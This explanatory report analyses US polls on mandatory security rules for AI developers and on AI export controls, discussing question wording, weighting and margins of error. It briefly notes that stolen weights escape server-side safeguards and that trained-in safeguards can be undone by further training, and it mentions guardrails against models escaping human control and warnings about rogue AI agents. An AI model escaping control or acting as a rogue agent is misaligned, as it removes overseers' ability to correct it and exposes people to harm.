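# American public opinion on security rules and export controls for advanced AI

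## What policies are Americans being asked about, and who is asking?

Since 2023, advocacy groups, trade associations, news organisations and research institutes have surveyed Americans on two kinds of policy for artificial intelligence (AI), usually with China as the named or implied rival. Security requirements legally oblige companies that develop AI to protect their systems, above all from theft by foreign governments. Export controls forbid sending a technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Both policies rest on the premise that a hostile actor with a powerful AI model could do harm or gain an advantage.

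### Theft, and the duty to prevent it

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. To find them, a developer feeds an enormous quantity of text through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. This expensive process produces a set of files small enough to fit on a few ordinary storage drives. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough chips to load them can run the model and get the same results as the developer. The developer may never notice that the files were copied, because it still has the originals.

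A thief who has a model's weights avoids some of the safeguards that apply to paying customers. A developer that sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but those checks run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. Developers also train some safeguards into the weights, but a thief can undo much of that with a modest amount of further training. The theft does not provide the staff and methods to build the next model, or the chips to run this one for millions of users.

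A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, through distillation, which means asking the model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies on AI policy, worries about both distillation and weight theft. MacKenzie wrote in *Poll*, a press release for the group, that ARI held a panel that treated the two together as "AI model piracy". A cybersecurity rule would do less against distillation, because the imitator already has access to the model as a user.

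In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked voters about a security requirement for companies developing powerful models. According to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), the companies would have to "implement strong cybersecurity protections for their systems" to keep foreign governments from accessing proprietary technology. AIPI gave respondents an argument for the policy (it protects American innovation and national security) and one against (compliance is costly and development would slow). In practice, companies would probably have to limit how many employees can copy model weights, encrypt the weights, monitor large transfers out of their networks, and have outsiders try to break in and report what they find. AIPI's wording included no specific measures or price, so respondents who supported the policy were supporting its aim rather than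 a particular way of achieving it.

Securing a model is a different duty from safety testing, which checks whether the model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model could pass the safety tests but be stored on a poorly protected server, or be well protected but still help its legitimate users cause serious harm. AIPI asked about the two duties separately in June 2026, but in other questions in the same poll it offered a single option that combined "safety measures and security standards", so a vote for that option doesn't show support for either part alone.

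### Four things to keep from an adversary

Questions about export controls are harder to interpret because pollsters often ask about several controls at once. AIPI's June question covered restrictions on sharing "AI software and hardware" with China, Russia and other adversary nations. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned a November 2024 poll that, according to Axios's summary, asked about a ban on exporting "AI products" to hostile foreign countries. Either phrase could cover the models themselves, the publication of model weights, rented computing power, or chips and the machines that make them. American law, as of December 2026, treats these differently, but a respondent who says yes may have any of them in mind, or none in particular.

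The strongest American AI models are closed, which means that the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Keeping a closed model from an adversary can therefore mean stopping the weights from leaving the country or turning away users. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, tried the first approach by adding a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the legal category for model weights.

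No general rule on models has taken its place, but the government has restricted two models by letter. On June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new models Mythos and Fable. The order covered users in every country, including allies, and Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's claim that access to a model counts as an export was new. A second letter, on June 26, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence for Mythos. Fable came back on July 1, but in the second half of July Anthropic could still offer Mythos only to approved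 American institutions, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts. These events suggest that the government can use the law to restrict a closed model, but only when officials decide to write to its developer.

Developers of open-weight models, which some polls call "open source", publish the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control once the weights are published. Because weights cannot be published to everyone except China, a restriction would have to stop the release itself, which would restrict American users as well as foreign ones. The January 2025 control did not cover open weights, and no published export rule has covered them since. In one of the proposals to the White House that Just Security collected in early 2025, the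 Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that curbing open models would give foreign adversaries the lead in them. Several leading Chinese developers already publish their weights.

Rented computing power is the least familiar of the four. Companies can train a model without owning chips by renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre, without any hardware crossing a border. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese firms barred from buying the best chips could apparently rent them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop anyone from getting around the existing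 limits through data centres in third countries.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which is small for a modern data centre. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it this power, and that Congress has not done so.

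The oldest and strictest rules cover chips. BIS has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries, or to companies anywhere with headquarters in China and other restricted states. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. BIS also controls the machines that make chips, and it widened those controls in December 2024, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. Some of these rules cover equipment made outside the United States with American technology, which matters because Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the equipment.

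US law already restricts AI chip sales to China by requiring licences, so a poll question about whether to have "restrictions" describes existing policy, while one about whether to "ban" sales describes a step beyond it. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped. Blackwell, the generation after the H200, remains off limits. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that as of early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put three stricter chip bills into the annual defence act, which had not yet passed.

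The word "adversary" in polls does not match the law. Pollsters usually mean China, sometimes with Russia or terrorist groups added. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as Macau and those under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as China, Iran and North Korea, so few respondents can have had the whole list in mind.

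### How a pollster gets from a thousand people to a country

A poll may sample adults, registered voters or likely voters. A sample of adults comes closest to representing "Americans". A sample of registered voters leaves out people who cannot vote or have not signed up, and a sample of likely voters includes only those the pollster expects to turn out, usually based on past voting or stated intention. The groups differ in age and education, so a result for likely voters may not hold for all adults.

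Pollsters can recruit respondents at random, which is expensive, or use a cheaper opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The Pew Research Center and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, recruit standing panels from randomly chosen home addresses and survey the members mostly online. Most polling by advocacy groups uses opt-in panels. Opt-in panel members may differ from everyone else in ways the pollster never measures, such as how much time they spend online, which could easily affect their opinions about AI.

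Weighting corrects for differences the pollster measures. If too few men answer, each man's answer counts for a little more than one. AIPI polled 1,007 likely voters through web panels on June 10–11, 2026, and weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also weighted by whether respondents had passed attention checks, which are questions included only to catch people clicking without reading.

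These corrections cost precision, and a reader can work out roughly how much. If 1,007 people came from a simple random draw, the margin of error for a result near 50%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, would be

0.98 ÷ √1,007 ≈ 3.1 percentage points.

AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, so its poll is about as precise as a random sample of (0.98 ÷ 0.042)² ≈ 540 people, a little over half the number it surveyed. Weighting explains part of the gap. The toplines (the published totals for each question) show that AIPI asked 823 people, or 82% of the sample, whom they had voted for in 2024, but voters made up 95% of the sample after weighting. If 823 is a raw count, as such figures usually are, each non-voter's answer counted as about a quarter of a response on average.

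The precision lost to weighting matters most when a pollster splits the sample. Democrats and Republicans each made up about a third of the June poll. If weighting reduces precision as much within each party as it does overall, each party's result has a margin of error of about 7 points, and a gap between the parties in a single poll of this size needs to reach about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

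The number of people polled can be misleading if used alone to judge a poll's precision. AIPI reported a margin of error of 3.5 points for its 2024 poll of 1,018 likely California voters, which is what a random sample of about 780 people would give. In larger polls, rounding hides this loss of precision. Morning Consult, a commercial firm that works with large online samples, reported a 2-point margin for both TechNet's poll of 4,005 adults and an ARI poll of just over 2,000 registered voters.

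A margin of error does not account for a skewed panel or a slanted question. The formula assumes a random sample, so for an opt-in panel even the 4.2-point margin is valid only if weighting has made the volunteers resemble the electorate.

### Who pays for the questions

A poll's sponsor decides what to ask, how to phrase it and which results to put in the press release. AIPI's self-description, published with its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, says it aims to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, has polled on that issue. TechNet has an opposing interest, since its member companies would bear the cost of new rules. Quinnipiac University, Fox News, Pew and AP-NORC have taken no position on these policies.

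| Asker | What it is | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI | Think tank | Favours regulation of advanced AI |
| ARI | Advocacy nonprofit | Favours regulation, and protection of weights and chips from adversaries |
| American Compass | Conservative think tank | Favours a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China |
| TechNet | Technology trade association | Represents companies that new rules would bind |
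| Pew Research Center | Research institute | No declared position |
| AP-NORC | News agency and research organisation | No declared position |
| Quinnipiac | University | No declared position |
| Fox News | Broadcaster | No declared position |

The companies grouped under "industry" in the table have different priorities. In the 2025 submissions that Just Security collected, Anthropic pressed for action against chip smuggling, while Google warned against "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, which rent out computing power.

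A sponsor with a cause can still ask fair questions. After critics faulted its earlier polling on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. This was the questionnaire for the 2024 California poll with the 3.5-point margin. Both sides helped write the questions before anyone saw a result, which is a better safeguard than a sponsor's assurance of balance. AIPI's June 2026 poll includes a more modest safeguard, the full text of its questions, so that readers can judge the phrasing.

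## How many Americans want security requirements for AI developers to be mandatory?

In AIPI's national polls since January 2025, between 64% and 70% of respondents have favoured a law requiring AI developers to protect their systems from theft, between 9% and 15% have opposed it, and about a fifth have been unsure. Fox News, Quinnipiac and Gallup have found larger majorities for rules on AI, but they asked about safety, testing or regulation as a whole, so their results are only indirect evidence of support for a security requirement.

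### Questions about theft

In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,228 people on January 19–21, 2025, 68% supported "mandatory cybersecurity standards" for developers of advanced AI to prevent "theft by foreign adversaries", 9% opposed them and 23% were not sure (*AIPI Toplines*). This was the first of two questions about theft in the poll.

AIPI then described a debate over the same policy and asked respondents which side they agreed with more. Supporters wanted the requirements in order to protect "vital systems for national security from foreign adversaries like China". Opponents called the requirements "burdensome regulation which will deter innovation" and said they would make it harder to give everyone access to AI. This time 64% sided with the supporters, 15% sided with the opponents, and 21% were not sure. Hearing a case against the policy probably explains much of the difference. Respondents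 had also just given an opinion on the policy, and some may have wanted to stay consistent with it.

AIPI ran this poll for Transformer, a news site about AI. Another website reposted the full topline results, and the 68% and 9% figures match those in Transformer's article *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

In June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters the question described earlier, which gave arguments for and against requiring "strong cybersecurity protections". 70% supported the requirement, 14% opposed it and 17% were not sure.

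The highest figure, which is also the oldest, comes from an AI Policy Institute (AIPI) survey of 1,481 voters on June 1–5, 2024. It asked about a law requiring the companies that build the most powerful models to use "state-of-the-art security" against theft by hostile actors. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, an AIPI press release, reports 80% in support and 4% opposed. Its description of the question mentions no cost of the law or argument against it. The margin of error was 5.0 points, equivalent to that of a random sample of about 384 people, making this the least precise of AIPI's national results on theft.

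AIPI surveyed another 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. TIME, which published the results first, reported that a majority supported stricter security practices at AI companies and that voters worried about China stealing the most powerful models. TIME gave no percentage for either finding, so the poll adds little to the others.

| AIPI's national polls | Sample | Margin of error | What AIPI asked about | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
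|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1–5, 2024 | 1,481 voters | ±5.0 | Law requiring "state-of-the-art security" against theft | 80% | 4% | Not given |
| January 19–21, 2025 | 1,228 respondents | ±3.5 | "Mandatory cybersecurity standards", no arguments | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| January 19–21, 2025 | Same respondents | ±3.5 | Cybersecurity requirements, arguments on both sides | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | ±4.2 | "Strong cybersecurity protections", arguments on both sides | 70% | 14% | 17% |

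All of these figures come from opt-in panels used by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI has tested its method against an outside pollster once, in 2023, when it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and target population. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that the results "tracked closely". That is some evidence that AIPI's panels and weighting do not distort its results much. But YouGov also relies on an opt-in panel, so the comparison could not reveal a bias that both firms' panels share. It also could not test the choice of questions, because YouGov used AIPI's.

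### Did support rise between 2025 and 2026?

AIPI's two questions with arguments on both sides give 64% in January 2025 and 70% in June 2026. A reader might take this as a 6-point rise in support, but each poll has its own sampling error, and the difference between them is less certain than either result alone. For two separate samples, the margin of error for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

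√(3.5² + 4.2²) ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

A gap of 6 points is just outside the 5.5-point margin. That margin applies to results near 50%, and sampling error is somewhat smaller at 64% and 70%, which reduces the margin to about 5.1 points. However, AIPI rounds its results to whole numbers, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from about 5.0 to 7.0 points, and the low end of that range is just inside the reduced margin. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the rise. The comparison is fair only if the two polls measured the same thing.

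AIPI worded its 2025 and 2026 questions about security requirements differently. In 2025 it named China and asked respondents which side of a debate they agreed with more. In 2026 it referred to foreign governments and asked whether respondents supported or opposed a policy. It also changed the arguments against the requirement, dropping the point about access to AI and adding compliance costs. AIPI weighted the 2025 sample to the 2020 election results and the 2026 sample to the 2024 presidential vote. In January 2025, two wordings put to the same people on the same days produced results 4 points apart, so a change in wording could account for most of a 6-point difference between polls.

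There is also little sign in the other answers that people changed their minds. Opposition went from 15% in January 2025 to 14% in June 2026, while the share who were not sure fell from 21% to 17%. Among people who took a side, support went from about 81% (64 ÷ (64 + 15)) to about 83% (70 ÷ (70 + 14)), a difference that sampling error could easily produce.

AIPI had used the exact June 2026 wording once before, which allows a better comparison. That poll surveyed 2,830 likely voters on January 17–21, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports that 68% supported the security requirement, 14% opposed it and 18% were not sure. The 2-point difference from June is within the margin of error for the difference, √(2.4² + 4.2²) ≈ 4.8 points, so the two polls show no detectable change.

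That comparison is limited because the January 2026 sample was not national. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) lists the ten House districts where AIPI polled, each in a different state. Voters in closely contested districts may differ from the country as a whole. AIPI also asked both samples, in almost identical words, about a bill requiring safety tests before release. Support was 76% in the districts and 71% nationally five months later. Opinion may have shifted, or the districts may have been more favourable from the start. The same uncertainty applies to the 2-point difference on security.

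The 2024 result is another reason not to read the series as a trend. Measured support was 80% in June 2024 and 68% in January 2025, a drop about twice as large as sampling error would allow. This seems more likely to reflect differences between the questions than a real fall in support, since people probably find it easier to approve of "state-of-the-art security" for the most powerful models than of "mandatory cybersecurity standards" for a wider group of companies. AIPI's results since January 2025 fit stable support of around two thirds.

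### Polls on safety testing

Pollsters have asked about safety testing much more often than about security requirements, and news reports sometimes present the testing results as support for AI "security". AIPI itself keeps the two separate in *The AI Safety Majority*. Its claim that support for federal oversight ranges from 59% to 78% is based on eight questions from June 2026, which do not include the cybersecurity question.

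The table lists the eight questions. The last column records whether AIPI told respondents that companies would have to comply.

| AIPI's question, June 2026 | For oversight | Against, or for the other option | Not sure | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | Yes |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | Yes |
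| Government focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | Not stated |
| Formal review before wide release, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | Yes |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% | Yes |
| A more formal safety review process | 65% | 19% | 15% | Not stated |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | Not stated |
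| Testing by government experts for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% | No |

The question behind the 78% result comes closest to including a security requirement, because one option would have mandated "safety measures and security standards". Respondents also read that models would need guardrails against bioweapons and against escaping human control, but the text did not mention theft. Some people may have understood "security standards" as protection against hackers, but the results don't show how many. The alternative was no new regulation of developers, which few people want. When AIPI replaced that alternative with a temporary ban on more powerful systems, support for the mandatory standards fell to 66%, and 21% chose the ban.

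AIPI had asked about a similar choice in January 2025, when 73% chose "safety mandates" and 7% chose no regulation. That version was stricter in one respect, since a government oversight board would have had to certify a model before release. In the press release for its June 2024 poll, AIPI reported that 80% preferred a similar package of mandates and certification. The same poll also found 80% support for a law against theft, which is a separate result. The release describes a choice between four approaches, but the 80% for mandates and the 24% it gives for letting companies regulate themselves add up to 104%, so respondents cannot each have picked just one.

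In June 2026, AIPI found similar support for a bill requiring safety tests (71% in favor, 13% opposed) and for the security requirement (70% in favor, 14% opposed). Respondents may have considered each proposal and liked both equally, or they may have been expressing a general wish for rules on powerful AI without thinking much about which rule AIPI was describing. The national totals fit either explanation.

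### Voluntary or required

In an AIPI poll, respondents preferred required government review of advanced AI models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Under voluntary review, companies "could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models", while under required review they would have to submit those models before releasing them. This question is the most direct test of whether people want safety testing to be compulsory, rather than just supporting testing, because the two options differed mainly in whether a company could refuse.

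AIPI says it paired most of its policy options with their strongest objection, but this question included no objections. Respondents were not told that required review might delay useful products, or that companies might ignore a voluntary scheme, so the result shows only which of two short descriptions they preferred. AIPI's question about protecting models from theft did not offer a voluntary alternative. The 70% who supported the security requirement were choosing between that rule and no rule, and some might have been satisfied with a promise from the companies.

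The AI Policy Institute reports from a later poll that three in four likely voters support the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that President Trump and six major AI companies signed in 2026. Voters who support the pledge may also want a legal requirement, or may accept the pledge as better than nothing. But the result makes it hard to argue from the testing polls that voters reject voluntary measures.

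Gallup found a similar gap between wanting rules and wanting the government to write them. In its survey, 97% of respondents agreed that AI "safety and security" should be subject to rules and regulations. When asked who should create the rules, 54% chose the US government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% chose each company writing its own. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people chose more than one answer. Rules that companies write together need not be legally binding, so the 97% figure is not an estimate of support for mandatory requirements. Gallup also asked about safety and security together, so the figure does not measure support for security rules alone.

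A Fox News poll asked about responsibility rather than rule-making and also found the public divided between government and industry. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% of registered voters said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, 51% said so of the federal government and 39% of state governments. The difference between the first two figures is within the margin of error. In the same poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% prioritized protecting the public interest over promoting innovation, while 19% prioritized innovation.

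The Fox News poll has a stronger sample than AIPI's. Two firms, one Democratic and one Republican, drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file on May 15–18, 2026. They interviewed 744 by telephone, and the other 258 answered online after receiving a text message. Fox reports a margin of error of 3 points, about what the formula gives for an unweighted random sample of that size. The margin therefore seems not to account for weighting, and comparing it with AIPI's 4.2 points would overstate the difference in precision. The poll is good evidence that voters care about regulating AI, but it didn't ask about testing or theft, and "protecting the public interest" could mean protecting jobs, children or privacy.

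### Vetting and independent standards

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank concerned with marriage and children, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans on May 7, 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* that 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety, 4% were opposed and 14% were neutral. The poll also found that 88% wanted evaluations for national security and 87% wanted vetting for the wellbeing of children and families.

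These figures show that government vetting is popular, but they are weaker evidence that Americans want it to be mandatory. When Mitchell published the results, officials were still arguing over an executive order on vetting. The New York Times had reported that the order would cover every advanced model. Mitchell's sources said that it would apply to companies seeking government contracts, and that officials might make vetting optional even for them. A respondent who approved of vetting could have had any of these versions in mind.

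Mitchell's article in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, also shows how easily the subject shifts from theft to other dangers. Its headline presents the draft order as protection against "cyber threats", and the article says early access to new models would help the country prepare for cyberattacks. These are attacks carried out with the help of AI, whereas a security requirement is meant to stop attacks on the AI developer itself. The 88% who wanted evaluations for national security were probably thinking of AI-assisted attacks, although YouGov's question would not have ruled out attacks on developers.

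In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is the strongest evidence from a pollster with no declared position that Americans would accept binding rules for AI companies. Unlike the Fox News and Gallup questions, this one combined a requirement with a drawback. Its sample of adults also represents the country more fully than AIPI's samples of likely voters.

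Quinnipiac released the poll after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and those warnings may have raised support. But the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had changed little since the university's March poll. Distrust of the industry may also help explain why so few people opposed outside standards. In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

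Quinnipiac did not specify what the standards would contain, and "independent" could describe standards from a government agency, a scientific body or a private auditor. A safety standard could include rules on protecting model weights, but respondents who had recently heard about rogue agents may have been thinking mainly of how AI systems behave. Quinnipiac's 86% therefore cannot replace AIPI's 70% as a measure of support for security against theft.

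Support for binding rules seems to hold up when people hear the case against them. A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted between July 30 and August 7, 2025, found majorities in both parties for five proposals in Congress to regulate AI within the United States (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, yet most still favoured the proposals. Steven Kull, who directs the programme, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". Similarly, in AIPI's January 2025 results on theft, 64% still backed cybersecurity requirements after reading that they were burdensome and would deter innovation.

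## How many want powerful AI models kept from foreign adversaries?

In six polls taken between May 2024 and June 2026, 62% to 64% of respondents supported banning or limiting exports of AI to hostile countries. Opposition was 13% to 16% in the five polls that reported it. The results were similar even though the polls had different sponsors, samples and questions. A seventh poll let people answer that they neither approved nor disapproved, and only 40% were in favour.

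Pollsters have asked much less often about cutting Chinese companies off from American cloud computing and letting developers publish powerful models for anyone to download, two policies that bear directly on the same aim.

### A ban on exporting powerful models

AIPI has twice asked, in identical words, whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. Each time, respondents first read arguments on both sides. In the text, supporters of a ban say that Chinese access to powerful American models is dangerous, that China currently relies on American technology to improve its own models, and that terrorists could use American models to aid cyber and biological attacks. Critics say that export controls threaten innovation and favour large AI companies over small ones, which would struggle to comply. They also say the government would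 find it hard to enforce the controls "without threatening open source AI models and increasing the cost of AI".

When the AI Policy Institute first asked the question, in a poll of 1,053 people on May 3, 64% wanted the ban, 13% did not and 23% didn't know. When it asked 1,228 people in January 2025, 63% wanted the ban, 15% did not and 23% didn't know.

AIPI's toplines for the May poll give no year, but 2024 fits best. The poll cannot date from May 2023 because AIPI launched that August, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). AIPI also weighted the sample to the 2020 election and referred to chip controls that the Biden administration introduced "last year".

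A third poll, which AIPI conducted in late June 2024, falls between these two. It surveyed 1,040 Americans, and TIME reported their views on theft without percentages. On exports, TIME reported that 63% thought it should be illegal to send powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. AIPI may have used the same wording, but TIME paraphrased the question, so this result is weaker evidence of stable opinion than the other two.

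AIPI's January poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, and its May poll had a margin of 4.9 points, equivalent to a random sample of about 400 people. The margin for the difference between them is √(4.9² + 3.5²) ≈ 6 points, so the polls rule out a large swing in support but could have missed a change of several points in either direction.

Earlier questions in both AIPI polls drew attention to the threat from abroad, which may have raised support for the ban a little. In May, respondents had just read that Chinese companies could get around American chip controls by renting computing power from Google or Amazon. In January, they had answered two questions about protecting AI companies from foreign theft.

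AIPI gave the two sides about the same number of sentences, but supporters had the weightier argument. They warned of biological attacks, while critics mostly talked about costs to companies. The critics' point about open source was probably the hardest to follow, because AIPI didn't define the term in the question. In May it explained open source only in the next question, and in January not at all. Respondents who did not know that a published model is available to everyone, including adversaries, had little reason to see why an export ban would threaten open source.

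### Similar results from other sponsors

In June 2026, AIPI asked about a different policy, limits on sharing "AI software and hardware" with hostile countries such as China and Russia. It told respondents that critics worry the controls would hurt American companies abroad and push other countries to build their own AI industries. Support was 64% and opposition 16%, with 19% not sure. The policy was milder than a ban and covered much more than models, yet the result barely differed from AIPI's earlier ones. Most respondents were probably reacting to the general idea of keeping American AI from hostile countries more than to how strict the policy was or what it covered.

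A survey for TechNet, the technology trade association, got a similar result from a much larger sample. Morning Consult (2024) polled 4,005 adults on November 21–24, 2024, and found that 62% supported a government ban on exporting "AI products" to hostile foreign countries, while 16% opposed it. Its summary of the question includes no arguments for or against the ban.

Morning Consult reported this result alongside four others on cooperation between AI companies and the government, such as companies helping government workers learn to use AI. Support for the five proposals ranged from 60% to 65%, and opposition from 16% to 19%. It is odd that policies as different as training civil servants and banning exports were about equally popular. Some respondents may have approved of anything that sounded sensible, in which case the 62% is weak evidence of support for export bans in particular.

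Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, asked American adults about a long list of policies for the research firm Public First. Respondents could say that each policy should happen now, might be necessary later, or was a bad idea. An immediate ban on exporting advanced AI technology to hostile governments had 64% support, about the same as making AI companies legally liable for harm. Only 24% wanted a new tax on the use of AI, and 22% wanted a ban on new AI research. People were willing to reject some of the policies, so a tendency to agree with survey proposals cannot fully explain the support for an export ban.

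The lowest figure comes from *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025), a self-funded survey of 1,000 adults by the survey company Verasight on April 9–15, 2025. Verasight asked whether people approved of "foreign policies that restrict China’s access to critical technologies, such as AI". 40% approved, 17% disapproved and 44% neither approved nor disapproved. Verasight gave respondents no arguments, and people without a view could easily choose the neutral answer.

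The neutral option accounts for only part of the difference. Among people who took a side, about 70% approved in Verasight's poll, compared with about 80% in the AIPI and TechNet polls. Part of the remaining gap may come from Verasight's question, which was about foreign policy towards China and "critical technologies" in general, with AI as an example. Verasight also recruited some of its panel at random, by post and text message, whereas AIPI uses web panels.

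| Poll | Sample | Policy | Support | Oppose | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, May 3, probably 2024 | 1,053 respondents | Make exporting powerful models illegal | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Dupont and colleagues, published May 2024 | US adults | Ban exports of advanced AI technology now | 64% | Not given | Not given |
| TIME, AIPI poll, late June 2024 | 1,040 respondents | Make exporting powerful models illegal | 63% | 14% | Not given |
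| Morning Consult for TechNet, November 2024 | 4,005 adults | Ban exports of "AI products" | 62% | 16% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 respondents | Make exporting powerful models illegal | 63% | 15% | 23% |
| Verasight, April 2025 | 1,000 adults | Restrict China's access to critical technologies | 40% | 17% | 44% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Limit sharing of AI software and hardware | 64% | 16% | 19% |

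### What the agreement between AIPI and TechNet is worth

AIPI wants tighter rules on AI, while TechNet represents companies that could lose sales under an export ban. TechNet had no obvious reason to slant its poll toward export limits, so the similar results make it less likely that AIPI got its majority for those limits through slanted questions.

But the two sponsors' interests are less opposed on China than on regulation. Rivalry with China is also useful to TechNet, which wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24, 2025 whether the many AI bills in state legislatures would make it harder to "beat adversaries like China", and 67% were concerned that they would. TechNet therefore has little reason to object to a finding that Americans want to keep AI from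 hostile countries, especially when no such ban on "AI products" is close to becoming law.

The two polls could also share errors, because AIPI and Morning Consult both interviewed people online and could have missed the same kinds of people. Neither poll described what a ban would involve. It might stop a company from selling chatbot subscriptions in China, selling software with AI features, or publishing a model on the internet, and TechNet's members would see those as very different losses.

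All seven polls asked about China, adversaries or hostile governments, but the Commerce Department's June 12, 2026 order to Anthropic on Mythos and Fable applied even to citizens of allied countries. Someone could support an export ban in any of the polls and still object to cutting off Canadians. AIPI finished its June 2026 interviews the day before the order. When AIPI (2026) polled likely voters on three export bills on June 18, the bills mainly concerned chips and the equipment to make them. No published poll on the Anthropic order has turned up.

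### Cutting Chinese companies off from American cloud computing

AIPI's May poll also asked whether to restrict Chinese companies' access to "cloud compute" from American companies such as Google and Amazon. Cloud compute is computing power rented over the internet, so Chinese companies can use it without importing anything. Supporters called the restriction the right next step after the chip controls, which Chinese companies could otherwise get around. Critics said it would push Chinese companies onto local hardware, speed up China's chip industry and damage business relationships with a key partner.

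61% favoured the cloud restriction, 10% wanted to let Chinese companies keep their access, and 30% didn't know. Of those who gave an opinion, about 86% were in favour, compared with about 83% for the ban on exporting models in the same poll. Overall support for the cloud restriction was slightly lower only because more people were undecided, perhaps because renting computing power is less familiar than exporting a product.

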